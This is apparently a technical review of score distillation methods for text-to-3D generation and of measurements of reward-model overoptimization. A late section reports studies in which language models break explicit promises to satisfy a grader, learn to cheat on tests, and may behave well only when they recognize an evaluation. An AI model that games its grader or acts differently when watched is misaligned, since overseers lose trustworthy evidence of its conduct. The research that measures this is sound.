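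*ProlificDreamer* designed this for several objects that share a caption and a second model. Suppose the lengths of pirate ships should have a standard deviation of 0.5, but those of the current ships have the right average and a standard deviation of only 0.25. After adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the critic's score at a distance $d$ from the average is $-2d$, and the score of the current ships is $-3.2d$. The difference is $+1.2d$, which pushes the ships apart. If the current ships had a standard deviation of 1 instead, their score would be $-0.8d$, and the difference of $-1.2d$ would pull them together. On average, SDS applies only the $-2d$, so it pulls the ships together in both cases.

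Ramanan and Rajagopalan tested this on 2D images, without cameras or captions. They trained a diffusion model on celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset and used each method to optimize 10,000 images in four groups of 2,500. The FID against real photographs was 236.8 for SDS and 16.6 for VSD, compared with 24 to 26 for ordinary 50-step sampling from the same model. The SDS images were nearly identical to each other, even though the ordinary sampling results indicate that the critic had learned plenty of variety.

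This result doesn't carry over directly to 3D, where people usually run VSD on a single object. Threestudio, the library used for most of the comparisons below, supports only single-object VSD.

### Better surfaces, but the same faces

VSD gives better surfaces than SDS even with one object. Wang and colleagues ran SDS and VSD in threestudio on 120 captions, using the same stages for coarse shape, geometry and texture for both. FID was 292 with SDS and 265 with VSD, where lower is better, and an image classifier labeled individual views of the VSD objects with higher confidence. VSD used an ordinary guidance weight.

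The improvement is mainly in texture. ProlificDreamer used SDS to refine the geometry of its meshes. Kyeongmin Yu's 2024 review, also titled *ProlificDreamer*, explains that SDS and VSD produced similar geometry when the mesh triangles were fairly large, although the developers expected VSD to do better on finer meshes. Wang and colleagues also used SDS for the geometry stage of their VSD runs.

ProlificDreamer still produced objects with repeated faces. Fei and colleagues found these or similar faults in 78% of its objects. *ProlificDreamer* lists repeated faces as a limitation and attributes them to the image model's weak response to words that describe the viewpoint.

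VSD also can't add detail that the critic lacks. In *Single Image to Textured 3D Object Generation in Frequency Domain*, Wang, Zhao and Li (2026) used Zero-1-to-3 as the critic. This model generates new views of a pictured object, but its images lack fine detail. VSD recovered more detail from it than SDS did, but the results were still too smooth.

### Why one object benefits at all

Wang and colleagues proved that SDS and VSD have the same expected update for a single object if the second model is exact. One object gives only one picture from a known camera, and a perfectly trained second model would have memorized it. Given any noisy version of that picture, the model would predict the added noise $\epsilon$ exactly, so VSD would become SDS at every step, not just on average.

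VSD's better texture must therefore come from an imperfect second model. An experiment in *Adversarial Score Distillation* supports this, though it covers only two captions. In theory, the program should train the second model to convergence before each change to the object, but in practice it takes about one training step. When the researchers followed the theory more closely by taking 50 steps, 2D images of a hamburger and a monster truck came out oversmoothed, much like SDS images.

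The pixel example from the flat-image experiments suggests a mechanism. SDS pulled a pixel from 1 towards the critic's blurred prediction of 0.5. A lightly trained second model shares most of the critic's weights, so its prediction is also blurred, perhaps at 0.55. VSD moves the pixel in proportion to the gap between the two predictions, which is 0.05, compared with a gap of 0.5 under SDS. As the second model memorizes the picture, its prediction approaches 1 and the full pull towards grey returns. The small network that Alldieck and colleagues trained produces a similar cancellation by design.

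Too little training is also a problem. If the second model were still an exact copy of the critic, the subtraction would leave

$$\hat\epsilon_\phi(z_t; y, t) - \epsilon_\phi(z_t; y, t) = \omega\,\big[\epsilon_\phi(z_t; y, t) - \epsilon_\phi(z_t; t)\big]$$

which is the caption term alone. In McAllister and colleagues' test on flat images, the caption term alone did slightly worse than SDS and much worse than VSD. The useful second model seems to lie between the two extremes. It has learned the general look of the current renders, such as their garish colours and smooth surfaces, without memorizing each view. This is an inference from the two extremes, since none of these experiments varied the amount of training in small steps.

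Ramanan and Rajagopalan explain the detail differently. They say that the second model learns the renders from all cameras as one varied collection, and that this variety shows up as detail in the object. But VSD gives the second model the camera position, and renders from a single position don't vary. Their explanation could still hold if a lightly trained model makes little use of the camera position. Such a model would also discourage repeated faces to some extent, yet they report that repeated faces persisted.

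Their 3D comparison of SDS and VSD also used a different critic for each method, so part of the large gap in ImageReward may come from the critic. At a guidance weight of 7.5, SDS with Stable Diffusion collapsed to empty space within 500 steps, so they ran SDS with DeepFloyd IF instead. They chose the low weight because they regard SDS at high weights as an approximation of VSD that uses the caption-free prediction in place of the second model's.

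### Entropic score distillation

VSD's second model learns what the object looks like from each camera but never compares one view with another. Wang and colleagues changed this with entropic score distillation, which brings back the entropy term that is constant in SDS. Half the time, the program trains the second model without the camera position (written $\varnothing$), so that it learns the renders from all sides as one collection. The update replaces the noise difference with

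$$\hat\epsilon_\phi(z_t; y, t) \;-\; \lambda\,\epsilon_\psi(z_t; y, t, \varnothing) \;-\; (1-\lambda)\,\epsilon_\psi(z_t; y, t, c)$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is VSD, and with $\lambda = 1$ the program subtracts only the camera-free prediction. The second model's caption leaves out view words because they would reveal the camera angle.

Suppose the front and back renders of a dog differ slightly. Without the camera position, the second model can't always identify which render is behind the noise, so its prediction is closer to a blend of the two. Subtracting that prediction pushes the two renders further apart. If all the views were identical, the two predictions would agree and there would be no push, so the method depends on small differences from the random start.

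The same repetition appeared in a test on flat images, which involve no cameras or back views. Wang and colleagues optimized one large picture of an astronaut riding a horse, but gave the critic only a small random window of it at each step, just as the critic receives only a partial view of a 3D object. SDS and VSD both produced duplicated figures, while the entropic method produced a single figure. The test used only one caption.

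The main test used 120 captions for objects with an obvious front. A caption counted as a success if people judged that at least one of three seeds gave a good object. A good object had to show the right thing from each side and have no invented details (such as a third ear on a panda), unrealistic colours or textures, or large floating fragments.

| Method | Captions with a good object | Share | Approximate success rate per run |
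|---|---|---|---|
| SDS | 18 of 120 | 15.0% | 5% |
| VSD | 23 of 120 | 19.2% | 7% |
| Entropic score distillation | 67 of 120 | 55.8% | 24% |

The last column assumes that all captions are equally difficult and that seeds succeed independently. Captions surely differ in difficulty, so the true rates per run may be higher than those listed. They are still below the shares in the third column unless all three seeds succeed or fail together.

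VSD succeeded on only five more captions than SDS, even though the criteria include colour and texture. With the same frozen critic and scene representation as VSD, training the second model without the camera half the time and subtracting part of its camera-free prediction added another 44. Better surfaces therefore did little to raise the success rate while the shapes were still wrong, and encouraging the views to differ raised it much more.

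Wang and colleagues also measured how much more certain a classifier's labels become once the camera is known. The relative gain in certainty was 0.12 for SDS, 0.14 for VSD and 0.33 for the entropic method. The entropic objective rewards something close to this measure, so the human judgments are better evidence. In side-by-side pictures, Perp-Neg and score debiasing helped with some captions but less consistently.

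The critic's bias towards front views was unchanged, so the result is good evidence that the objective contributes to repeated faces. But the remedy seems incomplete, because 53 captions failed with all three seeds. Some of those failures may involve other faults.

The weight also affects texture. For a caption describing a Michelangelo-style statue of a dog, $\lambda = 0$ gave repeated faces, $\lambda = 1$ removed them but lost realistic texture detail, and about 0.5 worked best. The loss of detail at $\lambda = 1$ doesn't fit well with the idea that VSD works because its second model hasn't memorized the views, since a camera-free model should memorize even less. Wang and colleagues suggest that renders from all cameras together are harder to learn. This is supported by their finding that the gradients exploded and the texture broke down when they trained a second model only without the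 camera.

### Changing the discriminator or the divergence

VSD can be unstable too. At low guidance weights, *Adversarial Score Distillation* shows the content of a flat image fluctuating during a run. The paper treats the second model as part of a discriminator, the network in a generative adversarial network (GAN) that learns to tell generated images from real ones. VSD trains this discriminator with only part of the usual GAN loss. The paper adds a term, with a weight $\gamma$ between −1 and 0, that rewards the second model for disagreeing with the critic:

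$$\|\epsilon_\psi - \epsilon\|^2 + \gamma\,\|\epsilon_\phi(z_t; y, t) - \epsilon_\psi\|^2$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is VSD's training loss. The resulting method produced detailed 2D images and recovered from an oversaturated starting picture. However, at $\gamma = -0.5$ a perfectly trained second model would predict $2\epsilon - \epsilon_\phi$, making the denoising pull twice as strong as in SDS. This method's benefits, like VSD's, therefore presumably depend on incomplete training.

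Do and Hua (2025), in *Text-to-3D Generation using Jensen-Shannon Score Distillation*, attribute mode-seeking to the reverse KL divergence. They aim to replace it with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is symmetric and can't exceed $\log 2$. They can't compute this divergence directly, so they approximate it without training a second model. Their method infers noise for the current render by running the sampler backwards, which gives one noisy image. It then denoises that image in one step and adds fresh random noise to get a second. The update is the difference between the frozen critic's predictions for the two noisy images. In a small simulation, the two predictions were positively correlated, so subtracting them made the updates less erratic.

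Do and Hua compared methods on T³Bench, a set of 300 captions. Each score is the average of a quality rating from ImageReward and a rating from GPT-4 of how well the output fits the caption.

| Method | Minutes per object | Single objects | Objects with surroundings | Several objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamFusion | 30 | 24.4 | 24.6 | 16.1 |
| MVDream | 30 | 47.8 | 42.4 | 33.8 |
| VSD | 240 | 49.4 | 44.8 | 35.8 |
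| Do and Hua | 70 | 56.2 | 52.5 | 45.7 |

VSD took eight times as long as DreamFusion. Do and Hua's method scored higher than VSD in less than a third of the time, so an explicitly trained second model isn't necessary for good surfaces.

Do and Hua also take the scores as a sign of fewer repeated faces, but the benchmark doesn't measure this well. VSD scores slightly above MVDream in every column, although MVDream did far better in Fei and colleagues' count of repeated faces. Do and Hua acknowledge that the problem remains for objects with both hollows and bulges, and suggest adding a multi-view critic.

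Their evidence on diversity is also mixed. Their objects scored more than twice as high on a classifier-based measure of variety as those from DiverseDream, a method designed for varied results (5.68 to 2.63). But image features from different runs were slightly more similar with their method than with DiverseDream (0.668 to 0.644).

*Dive3D* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares scores instead of densities. Its objective sums the distance between the critic's score and the renders' score over all noise levels, using an extra network to estimate the renders' score. In 2D tests with the caption "a realistic Japanese building", the KL-based method kept producing red and blue towers on sunny days, while the new objective also produced night scenes, snow, pavilions and houses. Its 3D results for a pirate ship in the sky were also more varied than ProlificDreamer's. These comparisons are visual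 and don't include a measure of diversity.

For one object and a known camera, the new objective may be closer to SDS than it looks. If the distance is squared, the extra network is exact, and the program treats the sampled noisy renders as fixed, the gradient is proportional to

$$\frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^3}\,\big(\hat\epsilon_\phi - \epsilon\big)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}$$

This is the SDS update with different weights on the noise levels, so any greater variety would have to come from those weights, a different distance function, or errors in the extra network, rather than from avoiding KL divergence itself.

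GPTEval3D uses an AI model to compare objects generated from 110 captions, with DreamFusion's rating set at 1,000. Dive3D's overall rating was 1,243, compared with 1,193 for DreamReward, 1,098 for MVDream and 1,013 for ProlificDreamer. These ratings don't isolate the effect of the divergence, because the full Dive3D system adds a reward model trained on human preferences and can use MVDream as its critic. DreamReward also uses a reward model. Benchmark objects took about an hour each, and the 3D diversity tests took about nine hours.

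Ramanan and Rajagopalan combine VSD's second model with the inferred noise of Lukoianov and colleagues. They show that inferred noise alone stops a population from collapsing but leaves it with less variety than the target. In their face experiment, inferred noise alone had an FID of 108.8, between those of SDS and VSD. Their method, probability-flow distillation, uses the second model to carry each render along a deterministic path to higher noise levels and adds up the differences between the two models' scores along that path. This removes the randomness that added noise causes in VSD's updates. In a Gaussian example, they prove that the population approaches the target faster than with VSD.

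On faces, the new method tied with VSD (FID 16.9 against 16.6). On 22 captions for 3D objects, it scored 0.89 on ImageReward against VSD's 0.68, with the same critic, guidance weight and compute per step, but repeated faces persisted. This comparison is fairer than the one with SDS, but it covers few captions and relies on a reward model that scores each view separately.

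## Measurements of overoptimization in reinforcement learning against reward models

Measuring overoptimization requires a trusted score at every stage of training, and collecting human ratings that often is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model instead of human raters. Later measurements still start from the formulas fitted in that paper.

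### The gold reward model experiment

The gold score came from InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy's score alone and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

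They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm called PPO changes the language model's weights, in most of these runs without a KL penalty. Both methods move the answers away from what the starting model would write. Gao and colleagues measure this distance as the square root of the KL divergence:

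$$d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n} \;\text{ for best-of-}n$$

With the starting model's gold score set to 0, these formulas fit the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how steeply the score rises, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty) sets how strongly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying several, so the formulas describe the curves without explaining them. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold near the start, where its slope is infinite.

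Setting the derivatives to zero gives the distance at which each gold score peaks:

$$d^*_{\text{bon}} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}}{2\beta_{\text{bon}}}, \qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{\,\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1}$$

If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-n, the peak is at $d = 2$. This is a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 147 answers per prompt to reach.

| Answers per prompt | KL divergence (nats) | Distance $d$ | Gold score |
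|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy score rises with each row of the table because the program picks the highest-scoring answer from a larger pool. But the answer it picks from 60,000 is worse than the one it picks from 10.

For reinforcement learning with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at 1.36 at $d \approx 2.7$ and returns to its starting level at $d \approx 7.4$. These distances aren't comparable with those for best-of-n, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

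Larger proxies gave higher and later peaks. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every proxy size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. If $\beta$ falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example, the peak rises from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves from 7.4 to 20 nats.

More preference data also raised the gold score and reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training a proxy on the same comparisons four times didn't. The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less than a 1.2-billion one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

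The smooth curves are averages over many questions. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55.

### Why the gold score falls

Optimizing against an imperfect proxy doesn't always lower the gold score. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent Gaussian noise. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for high noise, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. If the noise and the gold score have equal variance, the gold score rises half as fast. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example,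 a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true once answers become much longer than any it was trained on.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a review of reward hacking, cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the gold score may improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then improve. Which of these happens depends on whether the proxy's errors favor the same answers that optimization makes more common.

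The gold score in this experiment also comes only from a model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may resemble each other more than they resemble human judges. If the gold model and the proxy share a fault, both scores can rise while the answers get worse. In the same way, three CLIP networks all gave high scores to the version of DreamFusion that produced a many-headed dog.

### Later measurements with language models

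In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The team tested DPO and two related methods on summarizing Reddit posts, with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of the KL constraint. Their gold score was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

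All three methods overoptimized. When the constraint was loose, the best results often came after training on only a quarter of the data. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, though a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well.

The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost immediately, and the largest declined least. In DPO the language model is also its own reward model, so this result may be closer to Gao's finding that larger proxy reward models hold up better, though it seems to conflict with Gao's finding that the language model's size made little difference.

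These methods learn from a fixed set of answers and never query a reward model about new ones, so overoptimization doesn't require an optimizer that repeatedly queries a critic and exploits its errors. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to an under-constrained training problem, in which many solutions fit the preference data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. They model answers as having independent Gaussian gold rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. Write $K$ for the allowed KL divergence, $M$ for the number of comparisons, and $p$ for the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The average improvement over the starting model can't exceed

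$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Adding data therefore helps very little. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The allowed divergence should grow with $\log M$, so ten times as much data allows about 2.3 more nats.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for $M$ itself. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the results for that proxy don't clearly favor the square root. They used best-of-n and reweighted samples and didn't train a language model.

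The theory explains how high the gold score can get, but not why it later falls. The proof uses the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the data as the proxy, and optimizing harder against such an estimate never lowers the average gold reward. In this model, the average can fall only if the proxy is a worse estimate than the data allow.

A proxy can also do well on a fixed test and still be a poor target for optimization. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied language models that judge stories by writing out a verdict. Direct judges named the better of two stories immediately, while reasoning judges reasoned first. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold model on human-written stories. But when story-writing models were trained against the judges, the direct judges produced the higher peak gold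 rating in seven of eight comparisons. By the end of training, gold ratings had fallen from their peaks by an average of 60 points with direct judges and 130 with reasoning judges.

One 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge also worked better as a training target when its accuracy was 79.2% than later, when its accuracy was 82.3%. However, the advantage of direct judges may partly reflect the choice of gold model, which also gives direct verdicts and belongs to the same model family as the judges. When a different judge compared the stories, it chose those from models trained with direct judges in only 42 of 80 cases.

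### A failure that grows along with success

A single overall gold score can hide a specific failure. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates from eight camera frames the probability that the robot has done what it was told. The table compares this with training on the simulator's record of whether the drawer opened. The team then ran the trained policies on a real robot.

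| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with re-rendered frames | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Robometer barely distinguished successes from wrong-drawer failures, though the success rate alone would suggest that it had worked. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a random wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. The overall figure was higher because most failures made little progress and were easy to recognize.

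The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty explains the result. If the penalty is strong, a small reduction in it makes an outcome $c$ more common whenever its average reward is above the overall average:

$$\frac{\partial \log p(c)}{\partial (1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r]$$

Here $\beta$ is again the weight of the penalty. Before training, the average Robometer score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts and 0.32 overall, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the remaining failures. If every attempt received its group's average score, training with $\beta = 0.5$ would raise successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. These figures are close to the measured 27% and 25%, although the choice of 0.5 is arbitrary. Wrong-drawer failures can therefore become more common even if Robometer scores them below successes.

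Luo and colleagues used the same reasoning to make predictions before training. In a stacking task, they predicted which of three cube arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two. The rule matched the result in all nine of their main studies, and in seven of these they had made the prediction in advance.

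Their fix changes the frames that Robometer scores. After each simulated attempt, the program puts back every object that the instruction doesn't name and renders the frames again, so opening the wrong drawer looks the same as doing nothing.

In a more restricted version of the drawer experiment, wrong-object attempts had the highest scores. Under strong optimization these attempts came to dominate and success fell, which produced the usual overoptimization curve. The same process can therefore make a failure more common at one optimization strength and lower the gold score at another.

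### Whether the 3D artifacts count as overoptimization

A fault in score distillation counts as overoptimization in Gao's sense only if it gets worse while the objective is still improving. Published comparisons can rarely be used to test this, because they usually vary the guidance weight or the method. *Diverse Score Distillation* (2024), for instance, reports one FID, one caption score and one diversity score for the images from each of six methods, and these do not measure change during a run.

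In Gao's experiments, a stronger KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, so varying either one produced the same curve. In SDS, varying the guidance weight can't simply replace varying the number of steps, because the weight changes where the optimization ends up. In the example of the fox's redness, a run with a weight of 7.5 settles at 0.85 however long it continues, while a run with a weight of 100 moves toward 10.1.

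The closest match is *PlacidDreamer* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2024), which optimized flat images and compared their detail and colour saturation when quality was best and after long further training. The paper says that overtraining is widespread in 3D because the methods have no rule for stopping early. It also found that the caption term and the rest of the update pointed in conflicting directions more than 30% of the time. With a fixed guidance weight, the stronger caption term can then counteract the rest of the update, and the imbalance builds up over many steps.

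Researchers do publish curves over training time when they use score distillation to train a fast image generator instead of a single object. In *Score Distillation of Flow Matching Models* (2025), FID and caption fit both improved throughout training, but by less and less. In *Few-Step Diffusion via Score identity Distillation* (2025), when versions also trained on real images, caption fit peaked early and then declined while FID kept improving, possibly because training reused a small set of real images too often. Whether such a run counts as overoptimized depends on which score one treats as gold.

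Of the four artifacts, oversaturation best fits the definition of overoptimization. It gets worse if training continues after the image has reached its best state, and the update keeps pushing in the same direction. Gao and colleagues attribute overoptimization to the proxy's errors on unfamiliar answers, but oversaturation may have a different cause, because the fox becomes too red even when the critic's densities are exact. Errors in the critic can also affect colour. *Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation* (2024) reports that optimizing too hard against one image reward model strengthened the colours, while doing so against another muted them.

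Oversmoothing fits the pattern of overoptimization only when the run starts from a good picture. Blurring a photograph raises its density under a diffusion model, so an optimizer that blurs a sharp image improves its objective while making the image worse. A normal 3D run, however, starts from a shapeless blob, and there is no evidence that it becomes sharp before it becomes smooth. The optimizer may be approaching a smooth target from the beginning.

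The Janus problem usually doesn't fit this pattern either. When the critic judges one view at a time, a three-faced dog can have the highest score from the outset, so optimization doesn't have to produce a good dog first, and stopping early would leave an unfinished three-faced dog.

Fei and colleagues' two-stage method is an exception. When the second stage added the single-view critic, the automatic scores improved, but a few more objects had repeated parts. This resembles the robot that opened both the right and the wrong drawer more often, since overall quality rose along with one particular fault. An average score would not have revealed the increase in that fault.

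Low diversity is a different kind of failure, because a gold score rates individual outputs and does not measure how similar they are to each other. Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of the stories from one highly rated model began with the same line. The gold rating was near its highest at that point, so the problem did not show up as a decline in the rating. Diversity needs to be measured separately, for both stories and 3D objects.

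### Policies that model their grader

Gao and colleagues warned that their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their formulas might fail for models that could. Newer models can reason about how a grader will score them, but a 3D object can't because it consists only of numbers that describe its shape and colour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested how much a model's behavior depends on what it has learned about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other, these preferences were reversed. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

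They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions also followed the grader more often on average, though the size of the trend varied. When the documents described a conflict between two authorities that were not graders, behavior changed much less over training. The growing effect was therefore mostly specific to graders, not a general tendency to follow the documents more closely.

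In a separate experiment, the researchers tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests. Information about the grader shifted its behavior by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

The gap between proxy and gold scores may not reveal that a model is following the grader rather than the developers. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model following either one behaves the same way, so both scores rise. If the model also recognizes the gold evaluation as a test, it can do well there and behave differently elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues had to change what the model knew about the grader to tell which one it was following.

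A language model trained on many tasks can learn a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards, and use it on tasks it has never seen. Score distillation offers no example of this, because the run for each caption starts from a new random object and nothing learned about the critic carries over to the next.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, distinguish exploits of surface features, reasoning shortcuts, the evaluator, and the surrounding environment, such as test files or camera angles. Garish colour resembles the surface exploits. A 3D scene painted on a flat sheet is a kind of camera trick, but the optimizer reaches it by following gradients, without any model of the camera. The flat sheet is also visible to anyone who renders the scene from the side.

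## Experiments that combine reward models with diffusion models

Several research groups have added a reward model to score distillation, so that both kinds of critic act on the same object. Others have used a frozen diffusion model as the reward in reinforcement learning. These systems test the analogy more directly than comparisons between separate fields, because researchers can change the critic, or how it is used, while keeping most of the system the same.

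### Adding a reward gradient to score distillation

In *DreamReward*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024) first trained Reward3D, a reward model for 3D objects. They used MVDream to generate several objects for each of 2,530 captions, and annotators rated the objects on fit to the caption, overall quality and consistency between views. Starting from ImageReward, they trained Reward3D on about 25,000 comparisons. Reward3D scores four views of an object together.

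The program then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDS}}(\theta) - \lambda\, r(y, \hat x_t, c)$$

where $\hat x_t$ is the diffusion model's one-step guess at the clean views and $\lambda$ is the weight of the reward $r$. This resembles the logarithm of the KL-regularized optimum, $\log \pi_{\text{ref}} + r/\beta$. The diffusion model keeps the renders plausible, as a reference model would, and $\lambda$ takes the place of $1/\beta$. The reward's gradient goes straight into the pixels of the renders.

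Ye and colleagues raise $\lambda$ during the run and apply the reward only below a chosen noise level. At the end, they switch off the diffusion model and optimize the reward alone for 200 steps. This last stage corresponds to reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, although it is short and starts from a finished object.

DreamReward compares its method with five earlier ones, including MVDream, on 110 captions. The last column below shows its lead over the best earlier method, divided by the gap between the best and worst of the five.

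| Measure | Earlier methods, worst to best | DreamReward | Relative lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward3D (the training reward) | −1.60 to 0.25 | 2.59 | 127% |
| ImageReward | −1.52 to −0.35 | 1.83 | 186% |
| GPTEval3D rating | 1,000 to 1,224 | 1,480 | 114% |
| CLIP score | 0.222 to 0.257 | 0.274 | 49% |
| Wins in human comparisons | 97 to 375 | 478 | 37% |

Human judges found that the objects improved, but by much less than the training reward indicates. Part of the difference arises because no method could win more than 550 comparisons. Converting the win rates to log odds removes most of that effect and raises the relative lead only to 49%. The lead is largest on ImageReward, but ImageReward is not an independent check, because Reward3D is a fine-tuned version of it.

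The GPTEval3D ratings come from GPT-4V, which is independent of the training reward. DreamReward's 256-point lead over MVDream appears to be an average over six criteria. On the overall criterion alone, Bai and colleagues later reported a lead of 95 points. Ye and colleagues also asked 30 participants to rate objects generated from 20 captions on a scale from 1 to 6. Ratings for fit to the caption rose from 3.88 with MVDream to 4.88 with DreamReward, and ratings for quality rose from 4.40 to 5.03, while ratings for consistency between views stayed about the same (5.38 and 5.30).

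### Ranking or weighting the noise samples

A reward model can rank two images correctly and still have a misleading gradient. *DreamDPO* (Zhou, Xia et al., 2025) therefore uses only the ranking. At each step, it adds two different noise samples to the same render, and the diffusion model predicts a clean image from each. A reward model, HPSv2 by default, picks the better prediction. The update is the SDS correction for the preferred image minus the correction for the other.

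When the two scores are almost equal, the ranking is close to random, and subtracting one correction from the other leaves mostly noise. In tests on 2D images, this made the updates chaotic. The program therefore ignores the lower-scoring candidate when the scores differ by less than 0.001.

With MVDream as the diffusion model, this method raised the overall GPTEval3D rating from 1,098 to 1,203 and ImageReward from −0.58 to −0.35. The training reward came from HPSv2 rather than from either of these scorers, although HPSv2 and ImageReward were both trained on people's preferences between images.

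*Preference Score Distillation* (Leng, Tu and colleagues, 2026) did not reproduce DreamDPO's gain over MVDream. The paper compared its own method with both on the 40 captions for which MVDream had scored worst on PickScore, another image reward model. DreamDPO scored slightly below MVDream on PickScore, ImageReward and even its own training reward, a later version of HPSv2. The choice of captions should, if anything, have favored the alternatives to MVDream.

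Leng and colleagues also found that DreamDPO's artifacts resemble those of Yu and colleagues' method, which keeps only the caption term of SDS. A plausible reason is that DreamDPO subtracts one correction from another, and both contain the denoising term, which pulls the picture towards realistic images. Most of that term therefore cancels.

*RewardSDS* also changes which noise samples count, but it usually doesn't subtract any. It draws up to ten noise samples, denoises each noisy picture, scores the results with a reward model, and gives more weight to corrections from high-scoring samples. The table covers 2D images for 25 captions, and each row uses a different training reward. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which no version used in training, graded the images from 1 to 10.

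| Training reward | Gemini's grade | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain SDS) | 6.74 | 0.59 | 5.42 | 27.93 |
| CLIP score | 6.92 | 0.78 | 5.49 | 28.96 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.83 | 0.64 | 5.67 | 27.30 |
| ImageReward | 7.19 | 1.21 | 5.54 | 28.84 |

Each reward raised its own score the most, and most of the other scores rose too. The exception was that the aesthetic reward, which judges how attractive a picture is, slightly reduced the fit to the caption. When the researchers used it on 3D objects, it added bushes to one scene and changed the colours.

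Human raters also saw an improvement. In a test of ImageReward as the training reward, 50 participants rated 2D images for 100 captions on a scale from 1 to 5. On the half of the captions that came from COCO, average realism rose from 2.66 to 3.18 and fit to the caption from 2.85 to 3.93. For 3D objects made with MVDream, realism rose from 3.14 to 3.79.

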